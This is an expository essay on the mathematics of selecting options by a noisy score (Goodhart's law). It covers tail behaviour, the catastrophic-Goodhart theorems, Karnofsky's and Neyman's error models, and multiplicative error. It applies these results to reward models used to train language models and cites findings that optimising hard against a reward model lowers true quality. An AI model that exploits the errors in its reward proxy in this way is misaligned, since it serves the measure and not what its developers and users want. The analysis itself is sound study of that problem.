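# Selecting on a measure whose error grows with the true value

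## Selection on an imperfect measure, and what is known when error is independent

People who must choose among many options can seldom see how good each one is, so they choose by a score. A health ministry funds the programmes that did best in trials. An AI developer trains a chatbot towards the answers that a reward model (a program that predicts human ratings) scores highest. Score and quality may agree well across the whole range, but an option can reach the top of the ranking either because it is excellent or because its score includes a large lucky error, and anyone who selects only the top scorers gets both kinds. This is one form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. Chance error is enough to cause the problem, even if nobody cheats.

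Each option has a true value V and a measured score U, called the proxy. The error is X = U − V, so U = V + X holds by definition, and any assumptions concern how X behaves. Selection means keeping every option whose score is at least t, so a higher threshold t means harder selection. (Best-of-N, which draws N options and keeps the top scorer, works in much the same way, with N in place of t.) The selected mean, E[V | U ≥ t], is the average true value of the options that pass. An option picked at random has average value E[V], so selection helps to the extent that the selected mean exceeds E[V].

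Most of the known theorems assume that an option's error is independent of its true value. The errors of good and bad options then have the same distribution, and so the same spread.

### Regression to the mean

Neyman (2023), in *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?*, imagines a government programme that runs trials on 2,000 health interventions. The true quality of the interventions follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each trial adds independent normal noise with the same mean and standard deviation. If an intervention scores 4, the best guess at its true quality is 2.

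The reason is symmetry. The score is a sum of two quantities with identical distributions, so on average each supplies half of any given total. More generally, when V and X are independent normals with mean zero,

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

With noise of standard deviation 3, the fraction drops to 1/10, so a score of 10 implies an expected quality of only 1. This happens even though the trials are unbiased, because unbiasedness means only that interventions of a known quality v score v on average, E[U | V = v] = v, whereas the ministry knows the score and has to estimate the quality.

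Selection still works in this example. With equal spreads, about five of the 2,000 interventions would score 4 or more, and their average quality would be about 2.2, far above the unselected average of 0. Raising the threshold by one unit adds roughly half a unit to the selected mean, however high the threshold already is. Regression to the mean therefore reduces expected quality below the score by a constant proportion. This depends on the normal distribution, and other kinds of error behave very differently at high scores.

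### Light and heavy tails

Selection at a high threshold depends on the tail of each distribution, meaning the probability P(X > x) for large x and how fast it falls as x grows. Tails are usually compared with that of the exponential distribution, which shrinks by a constant factor with each unit increase in x. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Human heights are close to normal, and so light-tailed, and few American men differ from the average of 5 feet 9 inches by more than 10 inches. Wealth differs between people by orders of magnitude, which is typical of a heavy tail.

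A convenient way to see the difference is to look at the share of draws above x that also exceed x + 1.

| Distribution | Tail | x = 4 | x = 10 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | light | 0.009 | 0.000025 | practically 0 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | light | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Lognormal (its logarithm is standard normal) | heavy | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Pareto, a power law (tail 1/x²) | heavy | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

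If a value drawn from the normal distribution exceeds a threshold, the chance that it does so by at least one unit shrinks as the threshold rises. For the two heavy-tailed distributions this chance grows, and it is almost 1 when the threshold is high enough.

Proofs about heavy tails usually need slightly more regularity than the definition provides. A positive random quantity is subexponential if, for two independent draws, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows. The chance that at least one of two draws exceeds a large x is itself about 2 × P(X > x), so the condition amounts to this: the sum gets very large almost only when a single draw does. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, call this the principle of a single big jump, and illustrate it with distributions whose tails are exp(−x^α). Suppose two such draws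 add up to 25. With α = 2 they probably contributed about equally, with α = 1 every split is equally likely, and with α = ½, which gives a heavy tail, one of them probably contributed nearly everything. Practically all the heavy-tailed distributions in applied use are subexponential, the lognormal and the Pareto among them. (Confusingly, some writers on light tails use the same word for nearly the opposite property.)

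### When hard selection ends up useless

The researchers Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas worked out what these tails imply for a threshold that rises without limit. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, gave the proofs, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, restated them as part of a study of how developers train language models. The bad case has these conditions:

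- X and V are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a linear factor. Precisely, for some p > 1, the ratio t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0.

Then the selected mean E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V] as t rises without limit.

Suppose the threshold is 25 and most values in the population lie within a few units of zero. An option could pass with a huge value and an ordinary error, an ordinary value and a huge error, or a middling amount of each. The single-big-jump principle makes the third case rare. The lighter tail of V makes huge values rare compared with huge errors, but they must be rarer by more than a factor of t. Each option with a huge value puts a number near t into the average, so if such options were rarer by only a factor of t, their contribution would not fade. This is why the condition requires "more than a linear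 factor". Most options that pass therefore have ordinary values and huge errors. Among these, an option worth 2 needs an error of at least 23 and an option worth 0 needs at least 25. Those two events are almost equally likely far out in a heavy tail, so the score no longer separates the two options, and the options that pass resemble a random draw from the population.

The selected mean can rise above the population average before returning to it. In an example from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), V is uniform between 0 and 1, and the error follows a power law with a standard deviation only 1/256 of V's. As the threshold rises, the selected mean climbs, then drops sharply, and finally returns to 0.5, the mean without selection. The correlation between score and value over the whole population is above 0.9999. A high overall correlation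 evidently does not prevent selection from failing in the limit, although it can delay the failure.

Kwa and Thomas overstate this result by calling it "catastrophic". The result is that selecting is no better than not selecting, and independent error can never make it worse than that. For any fixed error x, an option passes the threshold when V ≥ t − x, and removing options from the low end of V cannot lower its average. Since this holds for every x, the overall average of V among the selected options is at least E[V]. How much is lost when that average falls back to E[V] depends on how good the unselected average was and on the resources used to select.

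### When hard selection keeps paying

The good case requires an error whose tail is lighter than every exponential. Kwa and Thomas state this condition using the ratio in the table above, P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t), which must tend to 0, as it does for normal error. If X is also independent of V, and V has a finite mean and no upper bound, then the selected mean grows without limit. V's tail can be arbitrarily light, even much lighter than the error's.

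The argument compares options above and below some value, say 10. An option worth less than 10 needs an error above t − 10 to pass, while for an option worth more than 11, an error above t − 11 is enough. Under the condition, this one-unit difference has an ever larger effect on the odds of passing as t rises. Options worth more than 11 may be extremely rare, but their rarity doesn't change with t, so the advantage of needing less error eventually outweighs it. The share of passing options worth less than 10 therefore goes to zero. The same argument works for values other than 10, and the mean value of the selected options eventually exceeds any given level.

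A light-tailed error is not enough to guarantee that the mean true value of the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises. Suppose V is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1. For an option worth v, with v below the threshold t, the chance of an error above t − v is proportional to e^v. Selecting at a high threshold therefore reweights the population by approximately e^v, and the selected mean approaches 1 even though V has no upper limit. In this intermediate case, selection beats a random pick, but past some point extra selection adds almost nothing.

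Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, put the three cases into one formula for values that lie within fixed bounds. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls, far out in the tail. At extreme scores the expected value of an option tends to

E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

For normal error, λ is infinite and the formula gives the highest attainable value. For Laplace error (an exponential on both sides of zero), λ is finite and positive, and the result is a plateau. For Pareto, lognormal or Student-t error, λ is 0, the weights are all equal, and the result is the plain average E[V]. Gui and colleagues describe the mechanism as "explaining away". If an option has one more unit of value, its extreme score requires one less unit of luck, and λ measures how much more likely that smaller amount of luck is. When λ is 0, the smaller amount is no more likely,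 so an extreme score gives no information about the option's value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated that, with exponential error and V uniform between 0 and 1, the selected mean levels off at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1 and at about 0.58 if the average error is 1, compared with 0.5 without selection. They also tried lognormal error on a computer. The selected mean seemed to rise, fall, and then rise again to a new high, though they had doubts about the numerics. Kwa and Thomas's theorem shows that the selected mean still tends to 0.5 in the limit, because lognormal error is subexponential and a bounded V has no tail.

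In the remaining case, both tails are heavy. If V is subexponential and its tail is heavier than the error's by more than a linear factor, the first theorem applies with the roles of V and the error exchanged. The average error among the selected options then returns to its ordinary level, and nearly all of a very high score is true value.

### Four outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four possible outcomes by looking at the mean value of the options that pass and whether score and value remain correlated among them.

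| Outcome | Selected mean as t rises | Correlation of U and V among the selected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | approaches the highest attainable value | stays positive | heavy-tailed V, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | approaches the highest attainable value | falls to zero | V and X both normal |
| Weak | stays below some level short of the highest | no condition | light-tailed V, heavy-tailed independent error |
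| Strong | approaches the lowest attainable value | no condition | only with error that depends on V |

(If V has no upper bound, approaching the highest value means growing without limit.) In the benign case, with normal V and X, the average value of the selected group keeps rising as the threshold rises, even though the ranking within the group becomes nearly useless. The ranking fails because the scores that pass a high threshold cluster just above it, while the values behind them stay as scattered as before. Someone who checked only the correlation between score and value among top scorers would stop raising the threshold too early.

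The weak category covers both catastrophic Goodhart and a bounded gain, which are quite different prospects for anyone deciding whether to select. Its formal definition would even admit a selected mean that settles below the unselected average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's 2024 paper uses the labels differently. There, "strong" means that score and value become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so their uniform value with power-law error is strong under the 2024 definition but weak under the 2025 definitions. Independent error can never produce the strong outcome in the 2025 sense, because it cannot push the selected mean below E[V]. Majka and El-Mhamdi produce it with an error that tends to be largest when the value is smallest.

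### The assumption of independence

Some evidence suggests that independence is the assumption that fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that one open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and found them roughly normal (a second test, on random strings of text, was ambiguous). That suggests light-tailed error, which, if independent of true value, would mean that harder optimisation keeps increasing true value. Yet earlier experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had found that true quality declined after enough optimisation against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value depend on each other, though they allow that the models in those experiments may have had heavier-tailed errors. They also warn that the obvious ways of relaxing the independence assumption fail.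 Even if the error averages zero and has a light tail at every level of V, hard selection can still produce no gain in V.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on theorems of this kind to call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They treat a regime in which true utility falls, possibly without bound, as the plausible default. The independent-error theorems don't support that assumption, because an outcome worse than no selection requires a link between error and value.

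Many measurements are off by a percentage of the true value rather than a fixed amount. A valuer who is typically 20 percent out will miss by thousands on a cottage and by millions on an office tower. Statisticians call error heteroscedastic when its spread differs between options. Here the spread rises with the true value, so the best options tend to receive the largest errors, in both directions.

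## Stating the error model: what does the spread depend on?

Higher scores tend to contain larger errors even when error is independent of true value. In the health ministry's trials, the errors have the same spread for every programme, yet on average half of any score is error. Large errors among the top scorers are therefore no evidence that the spread varies, or of what it depends on.

The spread could vary in at least three ways. Some options may be harder to measure than others, for reasons unrelated to how good they are. The spread may instead be proportional to the estimate, or to the true value. These assumptions have different implications for very high scores. If the spread is proportional to the true value, the best guess at that value keeps rising with the score. Under the other two assumptions, the best guess can peak at a modest score and then fall.

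### Some options are harder to measure

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell compares a restaurant with 3 online reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). The average of three reviews is much noisier, but the noise comes from the number of reviews and need not depend on how good the food is. When the noise of each option is known, allowing for it is fairly easy. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate, for instance, treated every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

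In *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?*, Neyman considers a harder case where nobody knows how noisy each trial was. Quality is again standard normal. Each trial adds normal noise with its own standard deviation s, and the logarithm of s is normal with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.7. The median s is about 2, and about two thirds of trials have s between 1 and 4.

If the ministry knew s, its best guess at the quality behind a score u would be u / (1 + s²). Since it doesn't, it has to average this estimate over the possible values of s, giving more weight to values that make the score more likely. A score of 2.8 is unremarkable for a trial with s = 2. A score of 10 would be seven standard deviations from the mean if s were 1, but fewer than two if s were 6. A score of 10 is therefore mostly evidence that the trial was very noisy, and a very noisy trial provides little information about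 quality.

Expected quality peaks at 0.57, for a score of about 2.8, then falls to 0.34 for a score of 10 and 0.07 for a score of 100. (With only two possible noise levels, the curve dips and then rises again, because no trial can be noisier than the higher level.) A quality of 0.57 is at about the 72nd percentile, so no score could lead the ministry to expect a programme in the top quarter. Four programmes picked at random would have about a 75% chance of including at least one above 0.57. A ministry that funds the programme with the highest score would do worse than one that funds the programme with the score closest to 2.8.

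The errors in this example do not grow with quality. Neyman draws the noise level, s, without regard to quality, so the error as a whole is independent of the value. Its standard deviation is about 3.3 among programmes of any given quality. The fall comes from the shape of the error distribution. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, a score of 10 would imply an expected quality of 0.85 and a score of 100 would imply 8.5. Instead, they follow a mixture of normal distributions with very different widths, which has a much heavier tail than any one of them. Because s is lognormal, the mixture is subexponential, and by Kwa and Thomas's theorem the selected mean returns to the unselected average.

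Gui and colleagues have a result that shows how much depends on the shape. Suppose the error is independent of the value and log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Normal, exponential and Laplace errors all qualify. Then the expected value never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of values. For normal error with variance σ², the slope of the curve at a score u is

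Var(V | U = u) / σ²,

which cannot be negative. However rare high values are, their rarity can flatten the curve but cannot turn it downwards. A downturn has to come from the error.

Statisticians see the same behaviour when they fit lines to data. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) illustrates it with a single data point that moves steadily away from the rest. If the model assumes normal errors, the point pulls the line with it. If the model assumes Student-t errors, which have heavy tails, the line stays with the bulk of the data. Student-t errors arise when errors are normal but their variance is unknown and follows a particular distribution. Researchers call this topic "resolution of conflict", since the outlying point and the other data are sources of information that disagree. According to *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t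 linear regression* (2022), a source should ideally lose all its influence as it becomes more remote. In the ministry's case, the score conflicts with what the ministry already knows about programmes in general, and it is the score that loses influence.

Neyman leaves open what happens if quality and noise depend on each other. He thinks they probably do, because the interventions whose quality is most uncertain beforehand may also be the hardest to measure precisely. As a simple case, suppose that programmes come in classes, from mosquito nets to political advocacy, and that within each class both quality and noise are normal with mean 0 and the same standard deviation s, which differs between classes. Within any class the expected quality is then half the score, as in the ministry's original trials. Since this holds for every s, the ministry doesn't need to know which s applies. The expected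 quality is half the score however high the score is, so the peak disappears.

This version also gives quality a heavy tail in the population as a whole, so it changes two things at once. But it shows that Neyman's result relies on noise being unrelated to quality. When the classes are pooled, programmes of extreme quality come mostly from classes with a large s, so their measurements also tend to be the noisiest.

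### The spread is proportional to the estimate

In GiveWell's 2011 argument, Karnofsky criticized donors who take a rough estimate of a charity's impact at face value on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high. His model measures the value of an action in standard deviations and gives it a normal prior (the distribution of values expected before seeing the estimate) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone then estimates that an action is worth X. The estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky gives its error a standard deviation of X.

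To combine two normal sources of information, one weights each by the inverse of its variance. The prior mean of 0 has weight 1 and the estimate has weight 1/X², which gives

adjusted value = (X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1).

This peaks at 0.5 when X = 1. Beyond that point a higher estimate lowers the adjusted value, which is soon close to 1/X.

Karnofsky applied the formula to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to do some enormous harm of size X unless paid a few dollars. A cautious person might give the threat a 0.01 percent chance of being genuine and so value giving in at 0.0001X. The mugger can then always win by naming a larger X. Under Karnofsky's formula, a larger X makes the threat less persuasive, so a threat to harm one person would carry more weight than a threat to harm a hundred.

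If the error grows in proportion to the estimate, a higher estimate is no stronger as evidence for a high value. An estimate of X with an error of X is √e, or about 1.65, times as likely if the true value is X as if it is 0, whether X is 1 or a million. A 2013 reply to Karnofsky, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, points this out and compares it with the prior, which makes a value of 10 about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0. Evidence that favours the high value by a factor of 1.65 does little to offset that.

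Independent evidence can raise the adjusted value, though. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a follow-up from November 2011, Karnofsky supposes that K independent estimates all equal X, each with an error of X. Their average has an error of X/√K, and the adjusted value becomes KX / (K + X²). This peaks at √K / 2, when X = √K, so four estimates that agree double the highest attainable adjusted value from 0.5 to 1. He concludes that when information is poor, donors should look for more independent lines of evidence instead of higher estimates.

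Much of the later dispute was about whether the error should grow so fast. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the follow-up, accepted that it should grow with the estimate but suggested an error of something like X/2 or √X. The choice strongly affects the shape of the curve.

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value | As X grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X / 2 | rises without limit |
| √X | X / (1 + X) | rises towards 1 |
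| X/2 | 4X / (4 + X²) | peaks at 1 when X = 2, then falls |
| X | X / (1 + X²) | peaks at 0.5 when X = 1, then falls |

Under Ord's square-root rule, the curve never turns down. In general, it does so only if the error grows faster than √X. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* proposed a variance of 1 + aX, with a around 3/4, so that an estimate close to zero would not count as almost exact. That rule gives X / (2 + aX), which also never falls. Karnofsky replied to Ord that the chance of the right answer being zero or less stays constant only under a linear rule. If the error equals X, that chance is always 16 percent.

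Another reader in the same discussion asked why it should be constant, since the right answer is surely more likely to be zero when the estimate is near zero than when the estimate is huge. The reader also asked why the error should be enlarged because huge values are rare, when the prior already allows for that. Ron Noble made a related objection on GiveWell's blog, that the more strongly an estimate suggests a charity is the best ever, the more probability the model has to give to its being the worst ever. This symmetry exaggerates the downturn. With a prior restricted to positive values, the adjusted value falls only from about 0.88 to 0.80, the mean of that prior, though a huge claim still leaves one with little more than the average.

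Karnofsky's best defence is in a footnote, where he argues that the size of an estimate is evidence of how large its error may be. If he had calculated that mosquito nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have concluded at once that he had made a mistake.

Readers discussing the GiveWell argument on LessWrong raised a similar idea. One imagined that the investor Warren Buffett offers you a free hand of poker, with a billion dollars for you if he loses, and said it would be absurd to ask him to reduce the prize to $100. Another replied that by the time you ask, it is already settled whether you are dealing with a charlatan. People who offer strangers a billion dollars may well be frauds more often than people who offer $100, so you may expect less from them on average. But this is because the large offer is evidence about the person making it, and asking that person for a smaller prize does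 not change whether they are a fraud.

This defence seems right to me as a matter of probability, and it also answers the charge of double-counting the prior. As Gui and colleagues' result implies, the rarity of high values cannot by itself make the curve turn down, but doubt about the source can.

In Neyman's example, the noise level is unknown before we see the score, and an extreme score is evidence that the noise is large. This reasoning doesn't assume that the error is proportional to the estimate. Expected quality also falls less steeply than under Karnofsky's formula. At a score of 10, it is 0.34, compared with 0.099 under the formula.

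Taken literally as an account of how scores arise, an error proportional to the score is impossible. Such an account has to specify how likely each score x is for an option with true value v, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. With a standard deviation equal to the score, the density would be

1 / (|x| √(2π)) × exp(−(x − v)² / (2x²)).

When x is much larger than v, the exponential is close to e^(−1/2), so the density is about 0.24/|x|. Scores between 10 and 100 then have a "probability" of about 0.56, as do scores between 100 and 1,000 and every further factor of ten. The total is infinite, so no rescaling can bring it down to 1. This means that scores can't be simulated from the model and the selected mean E[V | U ≥ t] is undefined.

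Karnofsky's later account, *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), avoids this problem by treating an estimate as a belief about what the estimate would become if its maker corrected the flaws and added what was missing. That belief has a mean and a standard deviation, and one pools it with other beliefs about the same action, giving less weight to the more uncertain ones. On this reading, the formula is a reasonable way to handle a single estimate once someone has judged how rough it is, but it doesn't describe a population of options from which someone selects the top scorers.

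The reading as a belief also risks double counting. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* warns that whoever made the estimate may already have lowered it because high values are rare, in which case applying the prior would count that rarity twice.

The 2013 reply also objects to the normal prior, which makes charities a hundred times better than a good one practically impossible. Karnofsky answered that the model works equally well if X stands for the logarithm of the impact. That is only partly true, because the expected impact depends on the spread of the logarithm as well as its mean. If the logarithm of impact has a standard normal prior and the estimate X has a standard error equal to X, the expected impact rises to about 2.2 as X grows, then declines toward 1.65, its value before any estimate. The downturn still occurs on the logarithmic scale, but it is mild.

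### The spread is proportional to the true value

Errors that scale with the true value arise when people multiply uncertain figures. A charity's cost-effectiveness, for example, might be calculated as the number of people it reaches, times the benefit to each, divided by the cost. If each figure is off by some percentage, so is the result. Sampling noise in a randomised trial depends instead on the number of participants and how much their responses vary, and there is no general reason why it should double when the effect doubles.

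Unlike an error proportional to the score, an error proportional to the true value makes a proper sampling model. Once an option's value v is fixed, so is the spread, and the score follows an ordinary normal distribution around v. The table compares the expected true value under four error models, all with standard normal values and normal noise. (For the last row, one multiplies the density of each value v by the density of the score given v, and averages numerically.)

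| Standard deviation of the error | Expected value at score 10 | Expected value at score 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every option | 5 | 50 |
| unknown, and unrelated to value (Neyman) | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| equal to the score (Karnofsky) | 0.099 | 0.01 |
| equal to the size of the true value | 2.94 | 9.76 |

A score of 100 would almost never occur in the first or last row, so the column for 100 is useful only for showing the direction of each model's trend.

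When the spread equals the size of the true value, a high score is strong evidence against a low value. To score 100, an option worth 1 needs an error of 99 times its spread, while an option worth 10 needs an error of only 9 times its own, larger spread. Unlike in Neyman's example, an ordinary option cannot have an extremely noisy measurement. The expected value keeps rising with the score because better options need less luck to score high, but it rises only roughly as the square root of the score because better options are also rarer.

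Proportional error is often easier to write as a multiplication:

U = V × M,

where M is a random factor that is independent of V. For the valuer who is typically 20 percent out, M has a mean of about 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.2. To express this as an additive error, subtract the true value from the score:

X = U − V = V(M − 1).

For an option worth v, the error X has mean v × (E[M] − 1) and standard deviation |v| × SD(M). If SD(M) is 0.2, the standard deviation of the valuer's error is $40,000 on a cottage worth $200,000 and $10 million on a tower worth $50 million. Although M is independent of V, X depends on V because doubling the value doubles every possible error. Theorems about independent additive error therefore don't apply to X, even though the valuer is equally reliable in percentage terms on every building.

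If M doesn't average 1, the scores are biased as well as noisy. Lognormal error, where M = e^(sZ) and Z is standard normal, causes this bias even though an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. The overestimates are larger in absolute terms, so the mean of M is e^(s²/2). That is 1.02 for s = 0.2 and 1.65 for s = 1, which makes the scores 65 percent too high on average when s = 1. Dividing every score by e^(s²/2) removes the bias without changing the ranking, and leaves a spread of V × √(e^(s²) − 1), or about 1.31V when s = 1.

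Converting an additive error model to multiplicative form takes more than a spread proportional to V. One can always define M as 1 + X/V when V isn't zero, but M is independent of V only if X/V has the same distribution at every value of V. The spread also doesn't determine the shape of M's distribution. In the last row of the table, M is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so about 16 percent of the time M is negative and an option worth 3 would score below zero. A lognormal M with the same mean and standard deviation is never negative and has a far heavier upper tail. Describing a measure only as "accurate to within 100 percent" doesn't specify which distribution applies, and the two behave very differently at high scores.

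Purely proportional error also implies that a worthless option always scores exactly zero, which is rarely believable. A more realistic model adds fixed noise, so that σ(V)² = a² + b²V². The fixed part, a, dominates when V is much less than a/b, and the proportional part, bV, when V is much greater.

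## Multiplicative error on positive values: take logarithms, then compare tails

Leave the fixed noise out for now, and suppose that every option has a positive value. Proportional error then becomes ordinary independent error in a different unit. Taking logarithms of U = V × M gives

log U = log V + log M,

and if M is independent of V, then log M is independent of log V. An option scores at least t exactly when the logarithm of its score is at least log t, so the same options pass on either scale. The theorems about independent error therefore apply, with log V as the value, log M as the error and log t as the threshold.

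M must be positive to have a logarithm, but this hardly restricts the argument. If V is positive and M is zero or negative, the score is too, so the option fails every positive threshold. We can ignore those draws and use the distribution of M given that it is positive, which is still independent of V. The argument therefore covers normal error with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

Two earlier results also apply to multiplicative error. Selection cannot do harm on average, because for any given error factor it removes only the least valuable options. Gui and colleagues' result implies that the expected value never falls as the score rises if the density of log M is log-concave, as it is when M is lognormal, exponential or Pareto. The downturns in Neyman's and Karnofsky's examples therefore can't happen with these error factors.

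After taking logarithms, the theorems describe the mean of log V, but people usually want a high mean of V. If 99 options are worth 1 and one is worth a million, their average value is about 10,000. The average of their logarithms corresponds to a value of only 1.15, so the average logarithm can reflect almost none of the value in a group.

Taking logarithms also makes tails lighter. A lognormal M has a heavy tail, but log M is normal. Even for a Pareto M, whose tail is much heavier, log M is exponential. *Convolution Tails, Product Tails and Domains of Attraction* (Cline, 1986) uses the more general fact that an exponential tail in log M corresponds to a power-law tail in M. So log M is heavy-tailed only if M has a tail heavier than any power law, which is rare in practice.

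### Lognormal values and lognormal error

Suppose log V is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², and log M is normal with mean 0 and variance s². Let

ρ = τ² / (τ² + s²),

the fraction of the variance in log scores that comes from true value. By the formula for regression to the mean, an option with score u has a log value that is normal with mean ρ log u. Its variance is τ²s² / (τ² + s²), which equals ρs². For any normal Y, the mean of e^Y is the exponential of Y's mean plus half its variance, and so

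E[V | U = u] = u^ρ × exp(ρs²/2).

With τ = s = 1, this is 1.284 × √u. By symmetry, a score of 100 typically combines a value of about 10 with an error factor of about 10. When the score rises from 100 to 10,000, the expected value rises from 12.8 to 128, and its share of the score falls from 12.8 percent to 1.28 percent. Selecting for higher scores therefore still finds better options on average, even though those scores exaggerate the options' values more.

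The exponent ρ determines how quickly this happens. Doubling the score multiplies the expected value by 2^ρ. With τ = 1, the results for three levels of error are:

| s | ρ | Expected value at score 100 | Expected value at score 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 85 | 7,150 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 128 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 9.4 |

GiveWell used this model in 2011, in a note Dario Amodei wrote for its post on expected value estimates. The note multiplies a lognormal true effectiveness by a lognormal measurement error, takes logarithms, and averages the prior and the measurement, weighting each by its inverse variance, which gives the same ρ.

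The note uses men's heights, which have a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3, to illustrate how weak a noisy measurement can be. Suppose someone measures two men with an error of 30 inches and gets 100 inches for one and 20 for the other. The best estimates of their heights are 69.3 and 68.5 inches, because the measurement gets a weight of only 1/101. If ρ were 1/101 for charities, a tenfold difference in measured cost-effectiveness would imply a difference of about 2 percent in expected effectiveness. The note concludes that a factor of 2 from a better-grounded source can outweigh a measured factor of 10. That requires 10^ρ to be less than 2, so ρ must be below 0.30 and the error's spread on the log scale must be at least 1.5 times that of the true values.

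The note is mistaken that M has a mean of one, which would make the measurement unbiased. Because the note gives log M a mean of 0, M has a median of one and a mean of e^(s²/2). Dividing the scores by that mean changes the expected value to u^ρ × exp(ρs²), which for τ = s = 1 is 16.5 at a score of 100, instead of 12.8. The exponent ρ stays the same.

The note ends with the best estimate of the *logarithm* of cost-effectiveness. Taking the exponential of this estimate gives u^ρ, which is 10 at a score of 100. This is the median of the possible values, and it underestimates the mean because a few of them are very large.

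For everyone above a threshold, the selected mean is

E[V | U ≥ t] = e^(τ²/2) × Q((log t − τ²)/r) / Q(log t / r),

where r = √(τ² + s²) and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With τ = s = 1, the selected mean is 5.7 at a threshold of 10, 15.8 at 100 and 143 at 10,000, compared with 1.65 for an option picked at random.

We can test how much of this is due to the link between error and value by computing X = U − V for every option and shuffling these errors among the options at random. This keeps the errors' overall distribution but makes them independent of value. Their upper tail is about as heavy as that of the scores and much heavier than V's, so the first theorem in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* applies and the selected mean returns to 1.65. It has already done so at a threshold of 10,000, where the original errors gave 143.

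After shuffling, an option worth 1 can receive an error of 10,000 that came from an option worth 100 or more. Before shuffling, it could score 10,000 only with an error factor of 10,000, which is 9.2 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale. An option worth 100 needs a factor of 100, or 4.6 standard deviations, which is about 10¹⁴ times as likely. Options worth 100 or more are rare, at about two in a million, but not nearly rare enough to cancel that advantage. An analyst who looked only at the overall distribution of errors would see a heavy tail both before and after shuffling, and might wrongly conclude that hard selection was useless in both cases.

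### Error factors lighter than any power law

The lognormal result holds far more generally. Suppose the tail of M falls faster than every power of x, meaning that P(M > cx) / P(M > x) tends to 0 for every c above 1. Lognormal, exponential and gamma error factors all meet this condition. If V also has no upper bound, the selected mean grows without limit.

The argument is the same as for light-tailed independent error, but with ratios in place of differences. An option worth less than 10 needs M above t/10, while M above t/20 is enough for an option worth more than 20. That advantage grows without limit as t rises.

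If M has a ceiling, a score guarantees a minimum true value. For example, if a valuer never overstates a price by more than a factor of 2, anything they value at 100 is worth at least 50.

The expected value can grow without limit but very slowly. Suppose V is exponential with mean 1. If the error factor M is also exponential with mean 1, the expected value at a score u is close to √u + ¼, or about 10 at a score of 100 and about 100 at a score of 10,000. If M is lognormal with s = 1, the expected value is only about 4.3 at a score of 100 and 8.2 at 10,000. (Both results come from multiplying the density of each value by the density of the error factor needed to produce the score, then averaging.) This lognormal error has a much heavier tail than V, so most of a high score is error. Above a score of 10,000, the expected value grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the score.

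### Power-law error factors and Breiman's lemma

Suppose that M has a Pareto-like tail, with P(M > x) close to c/x^α for large x. An option worth v passes the threshold t if M exceeds t/v, which happens with probability of about c × v^α / t^α when t is large. An option worth 2 is therefore about 2^α times as likely to pass as an option worth 1. Past some point, raising the threshold makes both options less likely to pass but barely changes this ratio, so it gives the better option almost no further advantage.

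Averaging the chance of passing over the whole population gives a result known as Breiman's lemma:

P(VM > t) / P(M > t) → E[V^α].

Leo Breiman published this theorem in 1965, as a step in a paper on another subject, *On some limit theorems similar to the arc-sin law*. Cui and Wang (2024), in *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector and its applications*, note that Breiman stated it for α between 0 and 1, and credit the full version to Cline and Samorodnitsky (1994), in *Subexponentiality of the product of independent random variables*. The theorem has many uses in statistics and insurance. For example, *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) applies it to the Student-t distribution, which has a power-law tail because a Student-t variable is a normal variable multiplied by an independent heavy-tailed factor.

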